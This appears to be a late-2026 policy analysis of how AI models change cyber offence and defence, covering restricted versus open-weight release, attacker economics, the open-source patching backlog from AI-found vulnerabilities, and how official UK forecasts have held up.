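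On the other hand, open-weight models can improve very quickly. Z.ai reports that GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, released two months earlier, and that further training alone more than doubled its scores on exploitation benchmarks. Z.ai had not expected the model's hacking ability to develop so fast. A developer could also decide to keep its weights private, which would lengthen the lag however capable its model was. Z.ai's two-week delay was a small step in that direction.

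### The argument over restricted release

The case for restricting the strongest models is that it gives defenders time. If attackers will have a capability in four to seven months anyway, maintainers of important software can use it in those months to find and fix flaws in their code. AISI calls this a window to prepare, and Fasano and colleagues say Glasswing provided such a head start. A developer that runs its own model can also watch for misuse, improve its safeguards, ban accounts and withdraw the model, but it cannot recall weights once people have downloaded them.

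The head start helps only if defenders use it, and restricting access limits how many of them can. About 50 organisations had Mythos Preview at first, most of them presumably with better security than the average hospital or town council. Baptista and Chen report that when Z.ai launched GLM-5.3, it argued that open-source developers and smaller security teams should have advanced defensive tools too. Z.ai was promoting its own product, but the complaint is fair, because vetting works best for organisations with security staff who can apply for access and use the model once approved.

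Safeguards can also block defenders during an attack. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, but their safeguards blocked its requests. It used GLM-5.2 on its own servers instead, according to Aspen Digital, a programme of the Aspen Institute, an American think tank. Z.ai had released that model less than a month before the attack. Vetting defenders in advance would help, but a victim that has not applied is unlikely to have time to wait for approval during an intrusion.

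Aspen Digital thinks the US government has focused too much on restricting models and too little on helping defenders use them. It argues that defenders have legitimate access to their own systems, more computing power and far more people than attackers do, but need tools and training to use these advantages. It also cites work by Niels Provos, who reproduced some of Mythos Preview's findings using older Claude models with better software around them. If older models can do this, withholding the newest one protects less than it appears to. This argument is stronger for finding flaws than for exploiting them, since the older models rarely managed to build exploits.

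Restricting access to a model also limits what outsiders can learn about it. Most researchers could not test Mythos Preview, so they had to rely on Anthropic's account or experiment on other models, as Fort did. Aspen Digital notes that Anthropic did not publish the raw data behind its Glasswing results. Government testers such as AISI fill part of this gap, but they choose what to test and cannot replace hundreds of independent researchers.

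Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute, quoted in *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk* (2026), said the clearest argument for open models is that they prevent power from concentrating in a few hands. Under restricted release, a few American companies decide which hospitals, banks and governments get the best defensive tools, and the US government can overrule them. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department restricted exports of Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for 18 days because of a reported way to bypass their safeguards. According to Aspen Digital, organisations now have to plan for losing access to the models they depend on.

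People also disagree about how bad an early open release would have been. In April the podcast host Rob Wiblin said it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals or hostile states got hold of Mythos Preview. Lambert claimed that the world would have been more or less fine after such a release. He said this more than a month after GLM-5.3's weights were released, when he could see little public evidence that much had changed. He revisited the claim in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026). By 30 October, after a burst of critical vulnerability disclosures and reported hacks, he largely stood by the claim but was "nervous about it".

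Lambert's observation is weaker evidence than it seems. A month is a short time, given how slowly attacks come to light. More importantly, GLM-5.3 arrived almost five months after Mythos Preview, and defenders had been patching in between. If little happened in September, the capability may never have been that dangerous, or the defenders' head start may have worked, and only an open release in April could have shown which.

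The two sides disagree less once timing is considered. Restricting a model helps most in the first few months, before any open-weight model can match it. After that, restriction stops fewer attackers each month but still inconveniences defenders. This is a reason to restrict a new model at first, vet defenders as quickly as possible, and loosen the rules for a given level of capability once anyone can download a model that has it. Anthropic's expansion of its vetting scheme in October, shortly after GLM-5.3 appeared, fits this approach. By November, withholding April's level of capability from defenders such as a hospital's security team had little remaining benefit.

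## Why might attackers leave available capabilities unused?

Most attackers can already get what they want by simple means, so they may not need a model that finds new flaws. That would explain why they leave available capabilities unused, but only for as long as the simple means keep working and the new ones remain hard to adopt.

In *Exploits don't cause cyberattacks*, the security researcher Joshua Saxe (2026) responds to predictions that Claude Mythos would set off a surge of attacks. He argues that attackers start from a goal and take the easiest route to it that their circumstances allow. For most, that route is a deceptive email, a stolen password or an old vulnerability. Saxe concludes that a larger supply of new vulnerabilities would change little, because attackers don't lack them.

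Saxe supports this by comparing new exploits with convincing chatbots, cloned voices and fake video, which are now almost free and take no special skill to use. Attackers adopted these tools gradually, as one option among several, although people had predicted a flood of fraud and misinformation. Using a new exploit against a real target takes more skill and infrastructure than adding a chatbot to a phishing business, so a sudden rush to new exploits seems even less likely. Saxe still expects attackers to use more AI over time. He wants researchers to ask which attackers a supply of new vulnerabilities would help, and what those attackers could then do that they can't do now.

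Elze (2026), writing for the security company TrustedSec in *Mythos, Memory Loss, and the Part InfoSec Keeps Missing*, reaches a similar view from published investigations of real intrusions. Ransomware crews mostly get in through stolen passwords, phishing and known flaws, and any sophisticated techniques tend to come later. But Elze also expects AI to make known flaws quicker to exploit. If he is right, ordinary criminals could gain a good deal from AI without using zero-days.

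### The economics of mass attacks

Long before AI could write exploits, researchers were asking why attackers do so little. Florêncio and Herley's *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) notes that most internet users appear to get through each year unharmed, even though many have poor security. The usual rule that a defence is only as strong as its weakest link holds for a determined attacker with one target. An attacker who goes after millions of people has to make a profit on average, after covering the cost of the effort spent on all of them, including those who yield nothing.

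Knowing the name of someone's dog may occasionally open a bank account, but finding out the names of a million people's dogs would cost far more than the information is worth. Herley (2016), in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, adds that a criminal's methods have to scale, which requires either costs that scale too or an efficient way to pick out worthwhile targets. Both arguments depend on prices, so if software made the research on each person almost free, such attacks could become worthwhile.

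Allodi, Massacci and Williams (2021), in *The Work-Averse Cyberattacker Model*, turned this reasoning into a model of when a mass attacker will bother to build a new exploit. The attacker already has an exploit that works on some machines, and that number shrinks as owners install patches. A new exploit has a large upfront cost, while the old one costs almost nothing to keep using. The best time to switch is

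T* = (1/δ) × ln[C/r − (δ/(λ + δ)) × M]

C is the cost of the new exploit and r is the revenue from each compromised machine, so C/r is the number of machines needed to repay the cost. M is the number of extra machines the new exploit would let the attacker compromise, λ is the rate at which owners patch, and δ measures how strongly the attacker prefers money now to money later. The formula applies when the expression in square brackets is at least 1.

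Suppose an exploit needs 1,000 machines to repay its cost and would open up 1,000 new ones, and λ and δ are equal. The expression in brackets is 1,000 − 500 = 500, and the attacker waits. If the cost halves, the expression falls to zero and the attacker no longer has a reason to wait. In this model, restraint can therefore end quite suddenly as exploits get cheaper. Allodi and colleagues note that when the cost approaches zero, their attacker becomes the "all-powerful" attacker of traditional security planning, who can use any vulnerability at will.

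One study tested the work-averse attacker model on records from the security company Symantec, collected in 2013 and covering more than a million computers for up to three years. Attackers generally used only one exploit for each version of a program and preferred flaws that were easy to exploit. In about 20% of cases, attacks 1,000 days apart still relied on the same exploit. Earlier work cited in the study found mass attacks on only about 100 of 50,000 known vulnerabilities. A 2015 version of the study, *The Work-Averse Attacker Model* (Allodi and Massacci, 2015), found that attackers kept an exploit for about two years before replacing it. How often new exploits appeared depended on how often the software changed, and knowledge of a vulnerability did not make them appear faster. This supports Saxe's view that finding more flaws does not by itself produce more attacks.

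In the one clear exception in the 2021 study, attackers used two exploits against the same version of Internet Explorer, which should almost never happen under the study's model. The second exploit was a rearranged copy of the first, so it cost almost nothing to make. This is only one case, but it suggests that attackers had been held back by cost, which AI reduces. In the tests described earlier, Mythos Preview built Windows exploits for about $2,000 each.

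The study has other limits. Its statistical model explained only about 10% of the variation in how many machines came under attack. Symantec could record only attacks that its products recognised, and the study deliberately leaves out groups that pick a few valuable targets. A rival explanation is that very few people could write exploits. Allodi and colleagues doubt this because many sellers were competing in underground markets. If the skill was that rare, an AI model that supplies it would change attackers' behaviour more than Saxe expects.

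### How much of the cost does AI remove?

An attack is worth attempting when the chance of success multiplied by the value of the target exceeds the cost of trying. With a 10% chance of success and a cost of 1,000, the target must be worth more than 10,000 (1,000 ÷ 0.1). How far AI lowers that minimum depends on how much of the cost it removes. For example, breaking in might account for 100 of the 1,000, and everything else, such as handling the stolen goods and collecting the money, for the other 900.

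| | Cost of an attempt | Targets pay above |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| AI makes breaking in ten times cheaper | 910 | 9,100 |
| AI makes everything ten times cheaper | 100 | 1,000 |

People who expect a surge of attacks have something like the bottom row in mind, while Saxe's argument fits the middle row. The difference is large if small targets far outnumber big ones. For example, if ten times as many targets are worth over 1,000 as are worth over 10,000, and the same pattern holds in between, the number of worthwhile targets rises by about 10% in the middle row and tenfold in the bottom row.

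A new method also has to save enough over the old one to cover the cost of learning it. If switching costs 4,500 in lost time and failed attempts, an attacker in the middle row saves 90 per attack and needs 50 attacks to recover that cost. An attacker in the bottom row saves 900 per attack and needs five.

For organised crime, much of the evidence points towards the middle row. According to Hughes and colleagues, technical skill matters less to a criminal business than administration, dealing with customers and turning proceeds into usable money. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* reports a workshop in which experts discussed what keeps people out of ransomware. The workshop's summary (2025) records the view that the hardest part of joining an established group is getting accepted, and that one group asked newcomers for a one-bitcoin deposit. Some participants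 thought newcomers could work alone using old ransomware code, but others replied that victims take a threat more seriously when it comes from a name they know.

Posts in the fraud communities that Sundriyal and colleagues followed up to January 2026 are consistent with this. Of 1,102 posts and comments that mentioned AI, 682 were in the community on hacking, 3 in the one on bank fraud and 5 in the one on money laundering. Members may say less about those later stages, but nothing in the forum suggests that AI had made them much cheaper.

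However, AI can do more than break in. An agent can also search hundreds of systems and sort through what it finds, which would otherwise take many hours of skilled labour. The rise in attacks in autumn 2026 fits this, since attackers quickly adopted agents while still exploiting familiar weaknesses. Saxe's argument that attackers don't need new vulnerabilities has held up, but they may still benefit from cheaper labour.

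### Habit, distrust and skill

Even a profitable method may go unused for years if people don't trust it or don't know how to use it. Dupont, Whelan and Paquette (2026), in *What hackers talk about when they talk about AI*, studied this stage of adoption in 163 conversations on 21 criminal forums between January and July 2025. Participants ranged from beginners to experts, and Dupont and colleagues judged that about 32% of the conversations showed high technical knowledge.

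Forum members had to choose between mainstream models, which were capable but had safeguards, and AI tools sold by other criminals, which had fewer restrictions but unproven quality. They mentioned 27 of these criminal tools in the conversations, but only six more than twice. Some tools seemed unfinished, and others disappeared within months for lack of buyers. Experienced members warned newcomers that certain tools were probably scams. Members also disagreed about whether AI would transform their work or merely distract them from it.

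The study is now mainly useful as history, because it ended before the first large espionage campaign run by AI agents. Some of the participants may also have been undercover security analysts.

Hughes and colleagues found that forum members began using Claude for programming on a large scale in January 2026, at about the same time as legitimate companies. Beginners still got little out of it, and people who finished a project often could not make money from what they had built. Many criminals had long relied on ready-made scripts that already worked, so a beginner had little reason to spend days correcting a model's mistakes.

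Hacker culture also discourages some attackers from using AI. Hughes and colleagues describe hackers who worried that relying on AI would erode their own skills, and forums where members regarded AI-written code as a breach of the community's values. Many newcomers also join the community to learn from other people and earn their respect, which a chatbot can't offer.

The security company Group-IB, by contrast, describes criminals as industrialising AI. It counted 23,621 new posts about AI abuse on dark web forums in 2025, with 298,231 replies. But Group-IB sells protection against such criminals, and its count measures interest, which can far exceed use. Dupont and colleagues' search tool returned 12,707 threads for seven months of the same year, and they discarded almost 99% of them as irrelevant or outside the scope of their study.

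Malcolm Murray had earlier surveyed experts who forecast large increases in cybercrime, and in 2025 he considered six reasons why the increases had not arrived (Murray, 2025). He rated slow adoption implausible, because criminals spend so much time online and ChatGPT had gained a million users in five days. He preferred two other explanations: that existing crime was already very profitable, and that AI could help with only some stages of an attack. The second is now much weaker, since models can complete whole simulated intrusions. His case against slow adoption is also weak, because rebuilding a criminal operation around a chatbot takes much longer than the few minutes needed to try one.

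Habit and distrust are more likely to delay attackers' use of AI than to prevent it permanently. Dupont and colleagues use a standard theory of how innovations spread, in which the first 16% of users adopt slowly and the next 34% follow once they have seen the results. If criminals follow the same pattern, a few well-publicised successes could quickly persuade many of them.

### Why a state might hold back

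Murray also thought it very unlikely that criminals were hiding their new abilities until the right moment, because this would take coordination among people who seldom cooperate. A state, however, can order its own agencies to wait.

States rarely explain such decisions, so outsiders have to infer the reasons from incentives. An exploit for an unknown flaw is most valuable while the flaw stays unknown. Each use risks discovery, after which the maintainers can fix the flaw and investigators can look for other places where the same attacker used it. A state therefore has to include the possible loss of the exploit in the cost of using it. In the earlier example, a target had to be worth more than 10,000 to justify an attack. If keeping the exploit secret is worth 100,000 and each use has a 20% chance of exposing it, the expected loss adds 20,000 to the cost of each attack, and a target has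 to be worth more than 210,000.

AI could make states less inclined to hold software flaws in reserve. A state that can quickly find another flaw loses less when an attack exposes the first. Waiting also becomes riskier if defenders are running similar models, because they may find and fix the flaw before the state has used it. But if an attack revealed how advanced the state's AI programme was, it would give away more than a single flaw, so the state might still save its best methods for a crisis.

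Hughes and colleagues expect any truly new uses of AI in hacking to come from organisations with research funding and strong incentives, such as state security services, but they think such methods would be slow to reach active use.

### Did AI drive the rise in fraud?

A reader replied to Saxe's essay that the flood he says never came had arrived. Losses from internet crime reported to the FBI rose from $4.2 billion in 2020 to $20.9 billion in 2025, an average increase of about 38% a year.

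The totals cover all reported internet crime. Fraud accounted for $17.7 billion of the 2025 figure, or 85%, according to Help Net Security's *Cybercrime losses break the $20 billion mark* (2026). The increase is still far too large to dismiss, but only part of it fits the timing of AI. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so widely available chatbots can't explain roughly the first two years of growth.

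The FBI counted AI-related complaints separately for the first time in its report for 2025. PPC Land reports 22,364 such complaints and $893 million in losses, about 2% of all complaints and 4% of all losses. Even if none of that money would have been lost without AI, it would make up only about 5% of the increase in total losses since 2020. For AI to account for half of the increase, actual AI-related losses would have to be more than nine times the reported amount.

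The true total could well be higher than $893 million. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* reports that the FBI said its AI figures might be too low, and victims often can't tell whether a person or a model wrote a message. But some of the AI-related complaints may concern scams that advertised an AI product, such as a trading program, without using AI to deceive anyone. This seems most likely for investment scams, where the FBI linked $632 million of the $8.6 billion in losses to AI.

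The available evidence therefore doesn't support the claim that AI caused most of the rise in fraud, although it can't rule out a share several times larger than the official one. The evidence also tests only Saxe's comparison with chatbots and fake voices. An investment scammer persuades people to hand over their money and doesn't need a software flaw. Data breaches, including those of personal data, are closer to hacking, and the FBI recorded about $1.7 billion in losses from them in 2025.

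## Will the gap close through patching or through attack?

Defenders and attackers can both apply the unused capability to the same flaws. If a maintainer finds a flaw first and users install the fix, an attacker who later finds it with an equally good model can't use it against them. If the fix comes too late, attackers can use the flaw to break in. At the end of 2026, well-resourced developers were closing the gap in their own code by patching. Volunteer-run projects and organisations with old systems were much further behind, and attackers are more likely to close the gap there.

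### From discovery to an installed fix

After a model finds a flaw, somebody has to confirm that it is real and report it to the software's maintainers. The maintainers write, test and release a fix, and then the owner of each affected system has to install it. By convention, finders publish the details 90 days after discovery or, if a patch comes sooner, about 45 days after the patch. Anthropic follows this timetable, which gives users time to update before attackers can read about the flaw.

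In April, by Anthropic's account, under 1% of the flaws that Mythos Preview had found had a patch. A message on a mailing list hosted by Openwall (2026) recorded the company's dashboard figures for open-source software on 22 May, and Anthropic last updated them on 2 November:

| | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate findings | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
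| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Reported but not patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The patched share rose from 0.4% to 1.7% of all candidates, and from 6% to 12% of those reported. But the backlog tripled, because maintainers received about 149 reports a week and fixed about 23 flaws. At that rate, they would need almost four years to clear the backlog, even with no new reports. The true backlog is smaller, because some of the 3,225 reports sent without an independent check won't describe real flaws, and because Anthropic misses some fixes that maintainers release without an announcement.

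In May, Anthropic explained the low number of patches partly by saying that most reports were still early in their 90 days. Those 90 days have now passed for the 1,596 flaws it had reported by then. Even if all 629 fixes were for those flaws, more than 60% of them would still have no known patch five months later. Most of the delay comes between reading a report and releasing a fix, since maintainers had responded to 3,635 of the 5,087 reports. Anthropic said in May that a serious bug took two weeks to patch on average, but that average can include only bugs already fixed, so it leaves out the ones that wait longest.

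Some flaws are also held up before they are reported to maintainers. Outside firms had confirmed 6,009 findings by November, but only 1,862 of those had gone to maintainers. Some of the rest were duplicates, and others were waiting because Anthropic lacked the people to process them. In October the company launched OSS Scanner, a tool that lets maintainers request a scan. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) describes how the tool leaves maintainers to check the results. The curl project had published 34 of the reports it received, of which it had rejected 19, confirmed six as low severity and not yet assessed nine, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026).

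Anthropic's two records of fixes have also diverged further since September. In November VulnCheck found 217 fixes in the detailed ledger, against 629 on the dashboard. Anthropic had not responded to Poireault's request for comment when his article appeared. Schneier had complained in June that the low patch numbers looked odd and that outsiders could not see the data behind them. The dashboard's figure is probably more accurate, because VulnCheck has traced 442 public CVEs to Anthropic, and maintainers usually publish a CVE when they have a fix.

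Companies fix their own code much faster than open-source projects do. In the three weeks after Anthropic released a scanning tool for business customers, they used Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities, or about 700 a week. The two rates cover different periods and probably different kinds of flaw. Anthropic attributes the thirtyfold difference to companies being able to change their own code directly, whereas open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers and a formal disclosure process. If that is right, a shortage of people delays open-source fixes more than technical difficulty does.

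In August Anthropic announced a fund of $35 million in credits for open-source security, according to TNW (2026). Grants will pay for patching, automating it, and designs that prevent whole classes of attack. A person still has to approve every patch from Anthropic's scans. If the credits cover only the running of models, they won't pay for more of the maintainers' time.

### What a published fix gives away

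A patch shows attackers roughly where the flaw was, and in the N-day study described earlier, a model could sometimes turn a patch into an exploit in under an hour. Publishing a patch can therefore increase the danger for anyone who hasn't installed it, because attackers may not have known about the flaw until then.

Aspen Digital cites a public dashboard, Zero Day Clock, that put the mean time from a flaw's disclosure to its exploitation at under one day in summer 2026. Meanwhile, the median time to fully resolve a flaw on the US government's list of known exploited vulnerabilities had risen from 32 days to 43. Moody's, the credit-rating company, found in October that exploited flaws typically take three months to patch, according to a headline in Infosecurity Magazine.

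Attackers never use most flaws, so the one-day figure doesn't mean that they exploit a typical flaw within a day. The mean probably also includes flaws that they were already exploiting before disclosure, where they learned nothing from the patch. But for the flaws that attackers do want to use, many owners patch weeks too late.

A simple calculation shows who loses most when attackers speed up. Suppose that half of owners install a patch within the median time, half of the rest within the same time again, and so on. The table gives the share of systems still unpatched when the first exploit arrives.

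| Median time to install | Exploit arrives after 30 days | Exploit arrives after 1 day |
|---|---|---|
| 43 days | 62% | 98% |
| 5 days | 2% | 87% |
| 6 hours | Almost none | 6% |

Organisations that patch slowly were already exposed when exploits took a month to appear. Those that patch within a week or so lose the most from faster exploits, because that pace used to protect nearly all of their systems in time and now protects few of them.

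Owners also have far more patches to install. CESNET's *Overview of interesting vulnerabilities* (2026) lists 318 fixes in a single November bulletin from the software company Atlassian and 204 in one release of Chrome. The Linux kernel project fixed more than a thousand vulnerabilities in one month, as Martin reported. Chrome normally updates itself, but an organisation that runs business software on its own servers may have to test each update in case it breaks something.

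The sensible response is to fix the most dangerous flaws first. The US cybersecurity agency CISA has told federal agencies to rank flaws by whether the affected system is exposed, whether attackers already exploit the flaw, how easily they could automate an attack and how much damage it would do. Ranking should help a great deal, since VulnCheck knew of attacks on only 2 of the 442 CVEs it had traced to Anthropic. But ranking depends on predicting which flaws attackers will use, and the Windows tests described earlier suggest that these predictions may become less reliable when they assume attackers will avoid flaws that humans found too difficult to exploit.

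### The organisations most exposed

*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025) argues that debates about whether AI favours attack or defence apply only to the well-run minority of companies. It calls most organisations "trailing-edge", meaning that they depend on old software, have few security staff and install patches slowly. British government figures cited in the paper show that only 32% of businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks, 40% used two-factor authentication, and 19% had given staff any security training in the past year.

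Murphy and Stone think this neglect has been fairly rational. There were more vulnerable organisations than skilled attackers, so most organisations could expect to be left alone. But AI makes each extra attack cheaper, which exposes organisations that were not previously worth attacking. It also produces exploits sooner, so matching today's best defenders would no longer be enough. Companies tend to spend more on security only after a damaging attack, so Murphy and Stone expect much of the improvement to come too late for the first victims.

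The earlier cost example showed that few additional small targets become profitable if AI makes only the break-in cheaper. Trailing-edge organisations also get some protection from their suppliers, because a business that keeps its email and files with Google benefits from Google's security team. Murphy and Stone accept this but reply that many customers also run their own software and equipment. The best-known victims of autumn 2026, such as the European Commission, were not obviously trailing-edge, though the same attack on a small firm would be much less likely to make the news.

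The danger is clearest in public services. Hostile states were behind 200 attacks on Britain's critical infrastructure in the first five months of 2026, according to Computer Weekly's *Hostile states launched 200 attacks on UK infrastructure in five months*. A state does not need each attack to make a profit, so a hospital or water company isn't safe just because attacking it would earn little money.

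Replacing old systems is slow for reasons that AI does little to change. In the public sector, the obstacles include skills gaps, high costs and fragmented responsibilities, according to the National Audit Office, cited in a briefing by POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology research office. A government review in 2025 found that funding usually went to programmes with quick, predictable returns. Experts told POST that AI cannot modernise old software by itself and that mistakes could do serious harm.

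### Do defenders gain in the long run?

The best theoretical reason to think so comes from a 2019 paper by Garfinkel and Dafoe, which Murphy and Stone summarise. Extra effort by both sides helps attackers when both have invested little, because defenders are unlikely to have found the particular flaw an attacker finds. As both invest more, it starts to help defenders, because a fixed piece of software has a finite number of flaws and defenders can eventually find nearly all of them.

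A small model shows how this works and what it leaves out. Suppose a program has *N* flaws, each side independently finds any given flaw with probability *p*, and defenders fix a share *f* of the flaws they find. The number that attackers can use is

*N* × *p* × (1 − *f* × *p*)

For a program with 100 flaws, this gives:

| Share of flaws each side finds | Usable flaws if defenders fix all they find | Usable flaws if defenders fix 40% |
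|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 10 |
| 50% | 25 | 40 |
| 90% | 9 | 58 |

As discovery improves, attackers gain at first and then lose if defenders fix everything they find, but they keep gaining if defenders fix half or less. Long-run optimism about AI therefore depends on defenders fixing flaws as well as finding them. By November, maintainers had patched only 12% of the open-source flaws that Anthropic had reported. That share should rise as they work through the backlog, but it includes flaws whose patches users may not have installed yet.

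The model is too pessimistic in one respect. Attackers and defenders may use similar AI models and so find the same flaws, in which case defenders would be more likely to have already fixed whatever attackers discover. The model is too optimistic in another respect, because it assumes software doesn't change. Murphy and Stone note that new features and even security fixes can introduce new flaws. Anthropic expects developers to use AI to catch such bugs before they release the code, which would prevent a patch gap for the bugs they catch.

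British officials have stressed different sides of the question. The NCSC wrote in its November annual report, quoted by Martin, that the "structural advantage will remain with defenders". Defenders own the environment, can monitor and change it, and can decide what behaviour is acceptable in it. The agency added that defenders would have to invest to realise this advantage.

Six weeks earlier, the NCSC's Dave Chismon had argued that defenders "simply cannot put AI to work in the same way attackers can", according to Martin's report. An exploit either works or it doesn't, which gives an automated attacker clear feedback to learn from. A defender often can't tell whether an action has made a system safer, and a mistake can shut down the service they are trying to protect, so a person has to assess each step and take responsibility for it.

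These positions are compatible if Chismon is describing the present and the annual report is describing a later period, when defenders have learned to automate safely. But his argument is a reason to expect a slow transition. AI is already good at finding flaws in source code because the results are clear. Much of the remaining delay is in tasks such as installing a patch on a hospital's live network, where the results are not clear.

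Attacks won't stop even if defenders gain an advantage in software. A guest commentary published by RUSI, a British defence and security think tank, suggests that if both sides can find flaws equally well, the advantage will move to areas where people can still contribute. Its examples are niche skills, operations against physical equipment, and insiders.

### How official forecasts have fared

Official forecasts have mostly underestimated how quickly attackers would benefit from AI. The NCSC's *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, published in January 2024, looked two years ahead, and its *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* followed in May 2025. In June 2026 the agency's chief executive, Richard Horne, gave a forecast for 2028, which RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* reports. The leaders of the Five Eyes cyber security agencies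 issued a joint warning, *The AI shift in cyber risk*, the same month. The NCSC's *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion*, which also looks ahead to 2028, and the annual report followed in autumn 2026.

| Date | Forecast | Record by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | More advanced uses of AI in attacks are unlikely before 2025 | Correct, as far as anyone has seen |
| May 2025 | Fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks are unlikely to 2027 | Came early in tests, and nearly so in attacks |
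| May 2025 | The time from disclosure to exploitation, already down to days, will shrink further by 2027 | Came early |
| June 2026 | By 2028, attackers will likely use AI to exploit known flaws in old technology at scale | Seems to have begun early |
| June 2026 | AI will transform attack and defence within months | Roughly on time for attack, not yet for defence |
| November 2026 | China and Russia will routinely use AI in cyber operations by 2028 | Not yet due |
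| November 2026 | AI-powered malware is highly likely to feature in a ransomware attack on UK critical infrastructure by 2028 | Not yet |

The NCSC's 2024 assessment was right about timing but less accurate on detail. It assumed no major breakthrough in AI and expected AI to help attackers mainly in deceiving people. It predicted "minimal uplift" in moving through networks, even for highly capable states, but within two years, hackers suspected of working for a state were using Claude to do that.

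The most important miss was the NCSC's judgement in 2025 that fully automated, advanced attacks were unlikely and that skilled people would need to stay involved. Less than a year later, models completed whole simulated intrusions. In July 2026 the security company Sysdig reported what it considered the first ransomware attack run from end to end by an AI agent. The agent rewrote its exploit code in 31 seconds during the attack, according to Aspen Digital. It is arguable whether that attack or the one on Taiwan's government was both advanced and fully automated. The NCSC had also not ruled such attacks out, since "unlikely" means a chance of roughly 25 to 35% on the scale that British intelligence analysts use. But anyone who planned around its judgement would have had far less time than they expected.

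The Five Eyes statement is harder to score because it gives no number of months and no measure of transformation. Its more specific claim was that assumptions about cyber risk can go out of date in "months, not years", quoted in Computer Weekly's *AI-powered cyber attacks may be just months away, warn Five Eyes* (2026). That claim held up well, since AI-assisted attacks on British organisations began to rise about three months later, and in December the NCSC advised that any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier was probably obsolete.

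On 3 November, Horne warned of a possible "unprecedented rise" in incidents in the coming months. The NCSC later said that AI-assisted attacks had already begun to rise by then. It is too early to tell whether that rise will be unprecedented.

On 1 December the NCSC responded to the Zero Energy results. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), the agency thought it "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could compromise some British company networks, especially those that don't meet basic government standards, but it did not regard the results as proof that AI could reliably break into any hardened organisation. It expected such attacks to be detectable, which helps only if someone responds in time. It also expected similar abilities to reach open-weight models during 2027.

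The advice was to take systems off the internet unless they need to be there, retire those that nobody can patch or monitor, and patch the rest "within hours (rather than days)". That deadline matches the calculation above, in which only owners who patch within hours stay ahead of a one-day exploit. Two-thirds of British businesses had no policy of patching even within two weeks, so they would find it very hard to meet. For them, taking a system off the internet is probably more realistic, since it also protects against undiscovered flaws and doesn't have to be repeated with every update.

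### Gradually or suddenly?

Several things make it more likely that the gap will close gradually. Criminals have been slow to change their habits and open-weight models have lagged behind the leading ones, which has given maintainers some time to prepare. Nobody has reported a wave of new exploits since open-weight models reached roughly April's level, and the autumn's attacks mostly used familiar weaknesses. Governments are also spending more on repair. Martin reported that Britain has allocated £70 million to a centre that will use AI to look for vulnerabilities across the economy and £60 million to the first phase of a national network of defensive agents. Neither project has had time to show results.

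The gap would probably close suddenly only if a strong capability became easy to use while many flaws remained unpatched. The backlog already includes 4,458 reported flaws without a known patch, and in November Anthropic had about 28,000 other candidates that neither its outside reviewers nor maintainers had seen. Many of these candidates won't be real or useful to an attacker, but anyone with a similar model could look for the rest. Exploit building improved abruptly between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, so a single missing ability can arrive quickly, and ARTEX shows that a ready-made tool can also spread quickly.

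ARTEX disrupted a major institution without using new flaws. A tool that was as easy to use but ran on an open-weight model as capable as GPT-6 Astra would test defences much harder, and such a model could arrive in 2027, based on the NCSC's forecast. The tool's effect would depend on how many systems their owners had patched or taken offline by then. Software that updates itself could be largely safe from flaws its developers had already fixed, but an old server that nobody maintains would still have its flaws, and many more people would be able to exploit them.
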